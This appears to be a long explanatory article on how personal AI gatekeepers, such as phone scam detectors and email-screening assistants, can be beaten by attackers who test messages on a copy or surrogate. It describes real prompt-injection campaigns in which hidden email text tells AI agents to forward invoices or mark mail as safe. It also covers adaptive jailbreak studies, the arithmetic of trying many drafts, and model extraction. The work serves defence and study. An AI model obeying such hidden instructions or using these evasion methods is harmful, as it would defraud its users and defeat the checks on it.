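# Security of personal AI gatekeepers when attackers can copy or simulate them

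## What personal gatekeepers do and how they are attacked

A personal AI gatekeeper screens messages, transactions or requests for one user and passes, blocks or queries each one. A simple example is a phone that warns its owner during a call that the caller sounds like a fraudster. A more ambitious one is an assistant that reads a person's email first and decides which messages deserve attention. Both descend from the spam filter and share its oldest problem, which is that attackers change their messages in response to whatever stops them.

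Many of the newer gatekeepers use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow a conversation as well as spot suspicious words. The model is stored as a file of numbers, and an attacker may be able to obtain that file or train another model that behaves much like it. Either would give the attacker a *surrogate*, a model they control that imitates the gatekeeper closely enough to test messages against. Someone with a good surrogate could privately try a hundred wordings of a fraudulent message and send only the one that worked. Whether the real gatekeeper still protects its user then depends on how good the imitation is and on what other safeguards the user's money has if a message gets through.

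### One invoice through the gatekeeper

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million scam emails. The sender posed as each target company's chief executive and asked its accounts-payable department for a bank payment of nearly $50,000. The emails included a fake invoice and a fake forwarded thread between the chief executive and a supplier. Suppose one of these emails goes to a bookkeeper who has a gatekeeper.

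The gatekeeper's model reads the email's text and attachment and, depending on how the software prepares the email, code and characters that a mail program never displays. It also receives any information the system has about the sender, such as whether the bookkeeper has had email from this address before and whether the address belongs to the person who signed the message. Another input is the bookkeeper's preferences, which may be a written rule, such as "ask me about any invoice from a new supplier", or a record of what she has accepted and rejected. Some designs also train a model on one person's decisions.

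In a common arrangement, the model uses all this to estimate how likely the message is to be harmful, and ordinary software compares that score with two thresholds. The software lets the invoice into the inbox if the score is below the lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above the upper one. If the score falls in between, the gatekeeper shows the bookkeeper a warning or a question, and she decides.

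The sender sees very little of this. A bounce shows that something rejected the email, but it may have been the mail server rather than the gatekeeper. A reply shows that the email reached a person or an assistant, and a payment confirms that the invoice got through. Usually the sender hears nothing, which could mean that the gatekeeper blocked the invoice, that the bookkeeper saw it and phoned her boss, or that she is on holiday.

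Two numbers describe how well a gatekeeper works. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of legitimate inputs that it blocks. Suppose the bookkeeper gets 1,000 emails in a month and 10 of them are fraudulent. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the gatekeeper lets through one fraudulent email and blocks about ten legitimate ones. Slightly more than half of the emails it blocks are therefore legitimate. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more fraud but also blocks more real invoices. Designers therefore like the third answer, asking the user, although a user who gets forty questions a day will soon approve them without reading.

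Both rates depend on the messages used to measure them. A miss rate measured on last year's scams gives the chance that an average scam from that year gets through, but it hardly applies to a message that an attacker chose because it gets through.

### What is in use in late 2026

The most widely available gatekeepers are on phones. Google's Scam Detection listens to calls for speech patterns common in fraud and warns the user during the call, but it cannot block anything. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the Gemini model behind it runs on the phone, which neither stores nor shares the conversation. The feature is off by default, and when turned on it applies only to calls the phone has flagged as possible scams, never to calls with the user's contacts. Google describes an IT professional in California who stayed on the line with a caller posing as his bank because the number,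 his name and his address were all correct. The warning made him hang up and check his banking app.

The model differs from phone to phone. Google's earlier announcement, *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, describes a version for Pixel 9 and later phones that uses Gemini Nano, the company's small on-device model, which had outperformed other models in Google's own tests. For text messages, Google uses its on-device Gemini model on recent flagship phones in the US, Canada and the UK, partly to catch romance and job-offer scams that build up over many harmless-looking messages. A simpler form of message screening is available in more than 20 countries.

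In October 2026, Kellen (2026), in *Google Brings Powerful Scam Alert Shields to Millions More Android Users*, reported that live scam alerts were coming to Motorola, OnePlus and Xiaomi phones. An optional mode in Google Messages adds analysis in the cloud (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*), so some of the screening now happens on Google's computers. In December, Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reported that Google was expanding scam detection worldwide and adding Gemini Nano conversations to Call Screen, which answers calls and talks to callers on the user's behalf.

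Google says its Android defences block or warn about over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total doesn't measure how many scams went unflagged or how many legitimate calls set off a warning, so it isn't enough to calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

One Android feature checks calls without relying on the model's judgment. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's own app and ends the call if the app reports that the bank isn't calling. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first partners. Persuasion doesn't help a caller pass this check, because the result doesn't depend on what the caller says.

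Apple takes a more mechanical approach on the iPhone with call screening, which it introduced in iOS 26 together with on-device spam protection (Apple, 2025). Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* lists three settings the user can choose from for numbers outside their contacts: let the calls ring, silence them and send them to voicemail, or ask the caller for a reason before the phone rings. With the last setting, the user reads the reason and judges it. Screening stops for 24 hours after a call to the emergency services and does not work while the phone is roaming.

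Email gatekeepers have wider powers. BizTech's *Q&A* (2026) describes assistants that read, summarise, route or act on email before an employee has seen the full message. Some products serve a security team instead of one person. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes two that the email-security company sells, an AI analyst that sorts and deals with the suspicious emails employees report and a second AI system that uses the results to write new detection rules. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, serves an individual user and can read their Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, mentions that it has a mode called "Act without asking". A gatekeeper in such a mode gives up one of its three possible answers, which is to ask the user.

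Agents that spend money are the hardest of these to describe, because the evidence comes from the attackers' side. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting AI agents send cryptocurrency. The attackers evidently expect some of these agents to have access to a wallet, but the finding doesn't show how many such agents exist or what checks apply before a payment.

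### Misjudging and obeying

A gatekeeper can let the bookkeeper's invoice through for two reasons. It may assess the message as intended but misjudge it, as a tired human clerk would, or it may follow an instruction that the sender put inside the message.

An attacker can mislead a gatekeeper with a convincing lie and no special trick. Ahmed's *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (September 2026) describes a case in which a fabricated email thread misled an AI summariser. Senders also pad their emails with innocent text that the recipient cannot see, so that the whole message looks more ordinary to a filter. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda, another email-security company, counted more than a million phishing emails of this kind. In one example, the sender copied the hidden text from a real newsletter.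 Sublime Security explains that enough innocent text can change a filter's verdict if the other signs of phishing are weak. In this example those signs were strong (urgent language, suspicious links, an imitated brand and a first-time sender), and Sublime's system caught the email.

A newer problem is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material an AI reads so that the AI follows the attacker instead of its user. This can work because a language model receives the user's instructions and an email as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, quotes the developer Apollo Raines, who calls this "the real flaw" and expects an arms race over each new way of hiding text. Whether the injected text reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts the email. Even if it does, the model may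 ignore the instruction, as Underhill (2026) points out in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports a September 2025 case that combined the two failures. A fake Booking.com invoice contained invisible text instructing any AI scanner to classify the email as harmless. Had the attack worked, the result would have looked like an ordinary miss, but the scanner would have made it by following the email's instructions. More evidence about the sender helps a model that misjudges emails, but it does much less for one that follows instructions inside them. In that case, the damage depends largely on what the system is allowed to do. A filter can at worst return the wrong verdict, while an assistant with permission to forward mail can be made to forward it.

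Writers disagree on what "direct" and "indirect" injection mean. Most, including Underhill, call an injection "indirect" when it arrives through outside material such as an email or a web page. Sublime Security uses "direct" for text that tries to make an agent act and "indirect" for text that tries to change a filter's verdict, and it counts the padding with innocent newsletters as indirect injection too. Under the definition above, padding that contains no instruction is an attempt to cause misjudgement.

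### Four levels of access

How far an attacker can prepare depends on what comes back from the gatekeeper. Security research usually separates the following cases.

| Access | What the attacker gets | What it means for the fake invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The numbers that determine the model's behaviour | The sender can run the model privately without limit and calculate how each change of wording moves the score |
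| Scores | A number for every message submitted | A fall from 0.91 to 0.84 shows that a change helped, even though the gatekeeper still blocks the invoice |
| Decisions only | Pass, block or ask | The sender learns which side of the threshold the invoice fell on, and nothing about how close it came |
| No contact | Nothing from the target | The sender has to guess, or work on something else that resembles the target |

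A stranger who emails the bookkeeper falls between the last two rows. Each email can in principle test the gatekeeper, but the stranger learns the result late, if at all, and it is mixed up with the effects of what the bookkeeper did. The products above differ in how much they reveal to a caller. When an iPhone asks for the reason for a call, the caller knows that screening is on and can tell whether the call then goes through. The Android warning appears only on the user's screen, so the caller has to infer it from a sudden hang-up.

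These levels describe access to the bookkeeper's own gatekeeper. An attacker has full access to a surrogate, whatever their access to the original. A sender in the bottom row can therefore work on a surrogate as if in the top row, but the results may not carry over to the gatekeeper.

### The hidden instructions of autumn 2026

Criminals had been writing for AI readers for at least a year before the campaigns that drew attention in October 2026. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), published in July 2025, described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. By July 2026 there was a small market. Sellers on criminal forums offered tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*. Proofpoint, also a security company, called the techniques experimental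 and speculated that most criminals had little reason to switch while deceiving people still worked so well.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an analysis, published by Barracuda on 7 October, of emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient, with the password in the email, and hidden text for the assistant. That text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, drawing the recipient back to an email he or she had sensibly ignored. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice carried a hidden instruction to add a task to the assistant's summary, telling the reader to change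 a supplier's payment details. An employee who distrusts strange invoices may well trust a to-do list written by her own assistant. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the campaign was.

The second case is closer to the bookkeeper's. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a run of fake invoices for around $88,000 that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. They imitated a North American cybersecurity company, carried the names of the target firm's founders or chief executive, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most went to financial controllers, with an invented reply chain underneath. Text hidden from human readers instructed any AI agent handling the mail to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to an address at the target's own company. The sender apparently hoped that an accounts-payable process there would pick it up as a routine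 item from a colleague. Forwarding an invoice is an everyday task, and an agent could do it without the power to pay.

Neither Mascellino nor Trent reports a victim whose assistant complied with the hidden instructions. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the concealed text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report it. Invisible text is also weak evidence that an email targets an AI. Microsoft (2026) searched email for hidden AI instructions using a rule that detected invisible characters, but instead found finance-themed phishing that used the same characters to get past ordinary filters.

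Criminals do write for AI readers, in small numbers and with unknown success. None of these accounts contains evidence that the senders tested their messages on a copy of a target's gatekeeper. Sublime itself ran the tests on several models in the October campaign. The senders do appear to have researched people and company mailboxes, since the forwarding address drew on the financial controller's username, but they could have used the same instruction against any model. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew that an earlier group of senders, who were padding emails with dull text, were "seeing what they can get away with", which sounds like trial and error on live targets.

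Proofpoint comes closest to showing something more deliberate. It found sellers trying different places to put an instruction in a PDF, and doubted that agents would process one of those placements as intended. The sellers were testing a technique in general, with no sign that they were trying to reproduce a particular victim's system. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, though, because a sender who practises on a surrogate does so on a private machine. The victim, or a security company that studies the email afterwards, receives only the final version.

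## What changes when an attacker can test in private

A gatekeeper that misses one scam in a thousand is safe against most senders. A fraudster who writes one fake invoice and emails it to the bookkeeper has a 0.1% chance of getting it through. The odds are much better for a fraudster who writes thousands of invoices, tries them all on a copy of the gatekeeper and emails only one that the copy let through.

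### Five thousand drafts

Suppose the copy is exact and the attacker tries 5,000 drafts on it. The copy has a 99.9% chance of blocking each one. Suppose also that its misses are independent, so that the result for one draft gives no information about the next. The chance that it blocks all 5,000 is then 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, and the chance that at least one draft passes is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

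On average, about five drafts pass. An exact copy gives the same answers as the original, so any of the five will also pass the real gatekeeper. The attacker sends one of them, and that is the only email the real gatekeeper sees. The gatekeeper is no worse than before, so an auditor who tested it again on ordinary scams would still find a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

About 700 of the 5,000 drafts are enough to give the attacker an even chance of getting one past the gatekeeper, and about 2,300 give a 90% chance. The attacker can offset improvements to the gatekeeper by writing more drafts. If the miss rate falls to 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 5,000 drafts gets through is still 39%, and writing ten times as many brings it back to 99.3%. To test the same drafts on the bookkeeper herself, the attacker would have to send her thousands of fake invoices, which she would presumably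 notice.

Few attackers will have an exact copy. With an imperfect one, what matters is the *transfer rate*: of the inputs that get past the surrogate, the share that also get past the real gatekeeper. An attacker who sends one successful draft then has a chance of

99.3% × transfer rate.

At a transfer rate of 20%, an invoice that passes the surrogate has about a 20% chance of passing the real gatekeeper, which is 200 times the 0.1% chance of a blind attempt. A transfer rate far below 100% can therefore still be dangerous. The surrogate is worthless only when the transfer rate is as low as the gatekeeper's ordinary miss rate, because passing the surrogate then gives the attacker no information. Measured rates vary widely and can be low. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports that 7%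 of the attacks that beat one small language model also beat another behind the same defence.

### Where independence fails

The 99.3% figure holds only if the drafts are independent, but five thousand versions of one fake invoice have a lot in common. If the gatekeeper blocks the invoice because the supplier is new and the bank account is abroad, it will probably block every rewording that keeps those two facts.

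Suppose, for example, that one scam idea in ten has a 1% chance of passing with each draft, and the other nine never pass in any wording. The average miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. But an attacker who picks one idea and rewords it 5,000 times now succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten the idea can never pass. Spreading the drafts over many ideas would bring the chance back up.

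Tests of AI agents show the same flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model 4.7% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% after ten, close to that estimate, but only 63% after a hundred.

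The gap was wider for the next model, Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that level. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. Attacks succeed quickly against some targets and hardly ever against others, so an average over both kinds poorly predicts how repeated attempts will fare against either.

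The independence assumption can also be wrong in a way that helps the attacker. The calculation assumes that the attacker writes 5,000 drafts in advance and learns nothing from testing them. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and uses earlier results to revise each attempt, so later drafts are better and the attacker may need far fewer.

The arithmetic also leaves out a limit on the attacker, who can only use a changed draft if it still does its job. Removing the request for money is the easiest way to get an invoice past a fraud filter, but it makes the invoice useless to the attacker. The first formal work on the problem centred on this trade-off between evading the filter and keeping the message useful.

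### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter earns points for sorting mail correctly and loses them for mistakes, with a heavier penalty for blocking a legitimate email. The spammer earns points when a spam email arrives and loses some for every change he makes to it, since each change makes the email slightly less effective at selling his product. He alters an email only if he can get it past the filter with changes that lose him fewer points than delivery earns.

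The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, then the standard method. It gives each word a weight according to how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds the weights up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter blocks the email if the score is above a threshold. The spammer has to find the easiest set of changes that lowers the score enough. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that he knows every weight, as an attacker with an exact copy would.

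The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The filter missed 94 of the original spam emails (about 20%). When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, the same filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to counter such a spammer. When an email looks innocent, this filter works out which spams the sender could have turned into it and how likely those were. It missed 93 of the spams with added words, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before anyone tampered with them, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It did worse against synonyms, missing 164 spams. It also depended on knowing the spammer's costs and method, which the owner of a real filter can only guess.

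Over repeated rounds, the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other without settling into a stable state. The spammer added innocent-looking words until the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. He then dropped them, and after another round of training the filter treated them as innocent again. In these later rounds the spammer no longer had the filter's weights, so he trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and planned his changes against that. This surrogate performed about as well as the filter it imitated, and surrogates have therefore been part of the field almost from the start.

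### How many queries are enough

A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers don't have perfect knowledge of the filter and have to learn about it by experiment. They therefore asked how many experiments a spammer needs, or in today's terms, how large a *query budget* (the number of inputs an attacker can submit to the target).

Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. He can submit any message he likes and learns only whether the filter blocked it. Write c(x) = 1 if the filter blocks message x and c(x) = 0 if it passes, and let a(x) be what it costs the attacker to use x instead of his ideal message. The best he can possibly do is the *minimal adversarial cost*:

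MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all messages with c(x) = 0.

Lowd and Meek call a family of filters "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds a message with this minimal cost using a polynomial number of queries. Roughly, this means the number of queries must not grow too quickly as the filter considers more features. If the method only guarantees a cost of at most k times the minimum, the filters are "ACRE k-learnable".

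The paper's main results concern linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message, as naive Bayes does. Suppose the attacker also adds up a penalty for the change he makes to each feature. If the features are continuous quantities, he can get as close as he likes to the lowest total penalty that gets a message through, using a polynomial number of queries. If each feature is a word that is present or absent, working out whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if every change carries the same penalty, the attacker can still efficiently find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

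An attacker can beat a filter with little effort without understanding it. Even a surrogate that judges most kinds of email differently from the gatekeeper may be good enough, provided it correctly predicts how the gatekeeper will respond to the few changes the attacker wants to make.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. They assumed a spammer who had a test account behind the same filter and sent himself messages to see which arrived. He didn't know the filter's nearly 290,000 features, so he worked from a list of ordinary English words. Each row below summarises 1,000 runs.

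| Words the spammer could use | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

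More than half the time, the disguised spam needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible disguise. The medians leave out runs in which the spammer never found a word that changed the filter's decision (16.3% of runs with naive Bayes and 27.6% with the other filter). Lowd and Meek thought that a spammer could usually get round this failure by starting from a different pair of emails. They also chose methods that were easy to analyse, and said that someone who knew about spam could manage with far fewer queries.

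Even the smallest median in the table, 9,000 queries, would take about 25 years to send to the bookkeeper's inbox at one email a day. Running the same number on a private copy is a modest computing job. The spammer's test account served the same purpose as a copy does today, because it ran the same filter and nobody else read the mail.

The theorems don't cover language models, whose response to a word depends on all the words around it. Lowd and Meek also left open what happens when a filter's answers are noisy or its owner retrains it often. Finding out how far the old results apply to today's gatekeepers will take experiments.

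### What near-unlimited feedback achieves

The broadest of these experiments is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They attacked 12 published defences, using whatever method seemed most likely to work against each. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user is the one trying to make a model break its rules. Most of the original publications had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

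In every attack, a program or a person tried an input, saw how the defended system responded, and used the response to improve the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how many resources that would take. They report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts or goals that succeed by the experiment's definition. It was above 90% for most of the 12 defences. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but they let through more than 95% of these attacks. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

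Four of the defences were stand-alone filters, the type most similar to a personal gatekeeper. Each reads incoming text and decides whether it is safe before a second model acts on it. After every attempt, the attacker saw the filter's decision and confidence score, and someone with a copy of the filter would have at least that much information. Three filters, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful inputs looked harmless on their own, so the filters could not have caught them without blocking much more legitimate text.

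People did even better than programs. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and together they beat every defence in every scenario tried, often with little information about what they were attacking. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues directly compared automated search with the human competitors, the search succeeded in 69% and the humans in 100%. A single fraudster would not match the human figure, because it combines the results of a large crowd.

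A defence called MELON runs an AI agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless task that the attacker doesn't know about. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the material it was reading and not from the user. An attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time. One who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time, because a long enough search turned up inputs that happened to work only in the first run. Secrecy therefore stopped some attacks, but fewer than one would expect for a defence that relies on it.

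These percentages show what an attacker with a perfect copy of the target could achieve, because the attackers had feedback from the real target at every step. A fraudster with a worse copy would do worse, so the percentages are not the odds of beating the bookkeeper's gatekeeper. The researchers also kept each defence's own test conditions, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend filters as an inexpensive way to stop unsophisticated attackers, who probably send most of the bookkeeper's fraudulent mail.

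An attacker with far fewer resources can also do a lot of damage. Bayoumi and colleagues gave their attacker ten attempts per goal and ran everything on consumer hardware, where one goal took about four minutes. They tried 300 harmful requests on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their strongest defence added warnings to every request and then had the model review its own answer. On Qwen, a fixed set of attack prompts beat this defence 9.7% of the time, while the attacker with ten attempts beat it 45.0% of the time. On Llama, the rates were 4.0% and 11.7%.

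Bayoumi and colleagues then checked where the attacker's advantage came from. They repeated the Qwen attack on 100 of the requests, but hid the model's replies from the attacker and told it only when an attempt had failed. Against the strongest defence, it still achieved 41 of its 100 goals, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage came from trying again. If that holds more widely, a gatekeeper gains little by hiding its scores and explanations from an attacker who can find out in some other way which draft passed.

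An earlier version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence had a weakness that any gatekeeper might share. It used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection, so as not to bother honest users. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe and passed them on with no defence, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers removed the classifier and accepted more false alarms.

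### Classifiers that make the attacker work

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which has spent heavily on classifiers that stop its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the user's question, and a second reads the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The researchers trained both on artificial examples that language models generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

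They invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions on a forbidden subject. They tested for this with ten such questions. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had succeeded. By the strictest standard, which required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no one got more than six of the ten.

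The prototype also refused many legitimate requests. A later version, intended for everyday use, refused far fewer. On real traffic, it refused an extra 0.38% of requests. It refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the system harder to beat while using less compute. Their most important change was to judge each answer together with the question that led to it, which makes coded language easier to spot. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

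| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. The improvement over the first row is convincing, but the difference between one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts from outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

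These numbers are much better than anything in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the testers had a harder job than a fraudster has. They needed one strategy that worked on question after question, while the sender of the fake invoice needs to get only one email through. The testers also had no copy of the classifiers to practise on, so all their attempts went through a system that Anthropic ran and could watch.

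For a while it also seemed that getting past the classifiers would make the model less useful to attackers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of jailbreak and to 49% under another. This is the same trade-off as in the spam game, where a disguise that works also makes the product worse.

By May 2026 that reassurance had largely gone. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the deployed classifier on three of Anthropic's models. The models lost less than 5% of their ability. The attack needed no inside knowledge but did need considerable resources.

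The attack was also conspicuous. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it is hard to stop in any single exchange but sets off many alarms while it searches for something that works, so the institute recommends looking for patterns across many requests. Seeing these alarms is probably the defender's biggest advantage over a persistent attacker. The defender loses that advantage when the attacker has a copy, because only the attacker sees the thousands of failed attempts the copy flags.

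### Agents under repeated attack in 2026

Developers of AI agents now often publish how well their agents resist repeated attacks, and the results have improved quickly. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each web-browsing test, and new safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

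The next model, Opus 5, did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

That 2.0% is a very good result. If the 15 attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success, slightly worse than one in a thousand and roughly the same as for the gatekeeper at the start of this section. We can't tell from this result how likely an attacker would be to succeed at least once in 5,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the chance would be above 99%, but the earlier Gray Swan results suggest that the true chance would be lower, perhaps much lower. The published tests stop at 15, 100 or 200 attempts, but an attacker with a private copy has no reason to stop there.

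The type of attack matters as much as the number of attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves as they ran. Scores on a fixed list of known attacks therefore make these models look safer than they are against someone who practises.

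More resistance can also mean more false alarms. In its documentation for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also says that it chose a wider safety margin for computer security requests and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless ones. A company can make that choice for a narrow and dangerous subject, but a bookkeeper whose gatekeeper blocked legitimate invoices would soon get complaints from suppliers.

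Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which people tried 6,000 times to hack an AI assistant and failed every time. He thinks models have become much harder to attack this way, but he still advises against using them where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. His caution is reasonable even if attackers' methods don't improve. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 straight failures would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, an attacker who tested 5,000 drafts on an exact copy would have about a 92% chance of finding one that works.

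## Copying a screening model by questioning it

An attacker who can't get the gatekeeper's own file may still be able to train a surrogate and try 5,000 fake invoices on it in private. This is called *model extraction*. The attacker sends the target chosen inputs, records its answers and trains the surrogate on them, without needing to see inside the target. According to cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), a blog post by security researchers, the target can sit behind an online service or run on a device such as a phone, since both kinds take inputs and return predictions.

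### From answers to a surrogate

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide the process into writing queries, collecting responses and training. Call the target M, and suppose the attacker's query budget allows N questions. The attacker ends up with a list of questions and answers:

D = {(x₁, M(x₁)), (x₂, M(x₂)), …, (x_N, M(x_N))}

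The surrogate M′ is the model that disagrees least with the answers on that list:

M′ = arg min over M′ in H of Σ L(M′(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

H is the set of models the attacker could train, for example every possible setting of the numbers in a small language model. L is the *loss*, which measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the recorded one. For the bookkeeper's gatekeeper, x would be an email, and y would be a score or a decision to pass, block or ask. With decisions, the simplest loss is 0 if the two models' decisions match and 1 if they don't, so the sum counts disagreements. In practice, attackers use a smoother loss that also shows which small adjustments to the surrogate would improve the match.

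This formula does not include the correct answer. If the gatekeeper passes a fraudulent invoice, the attacker lists it as acceptable, and training pushes the surrogate to accept it too. This helps the attacker, who is looking for the gatekeeper's mistakes.

The sum also covers only the emails the attacker sent, so a surrogate could match the gatekeeper on every one of them and differ on the next. If the attacker sent a thousand ordinary newsletters and the gatekeeper passed them all, the surrogate would learn almost nothing about how the gatekeeper handles fake invoices. Much of the research on extraction is therefore about choosing more informative questions.

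### Copying abilities and copying decisions

People who copy a model may want quite different things from it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two goals:

accuracy = the probability that M′(x) is the correct answer

*fidelity* = the probability that M′(x) is the same as M(x)

Accuracy and fidelity to the original are conflicting goals whenever the original makes mistakes. A thief who wants a useful product without paying to develop it wants the copy to be accurate, even where the original is wrong. Someone preparing an attack wants the copy to make the same mistakes as the original, because an input that fools the copy is then more likely to fool the original.

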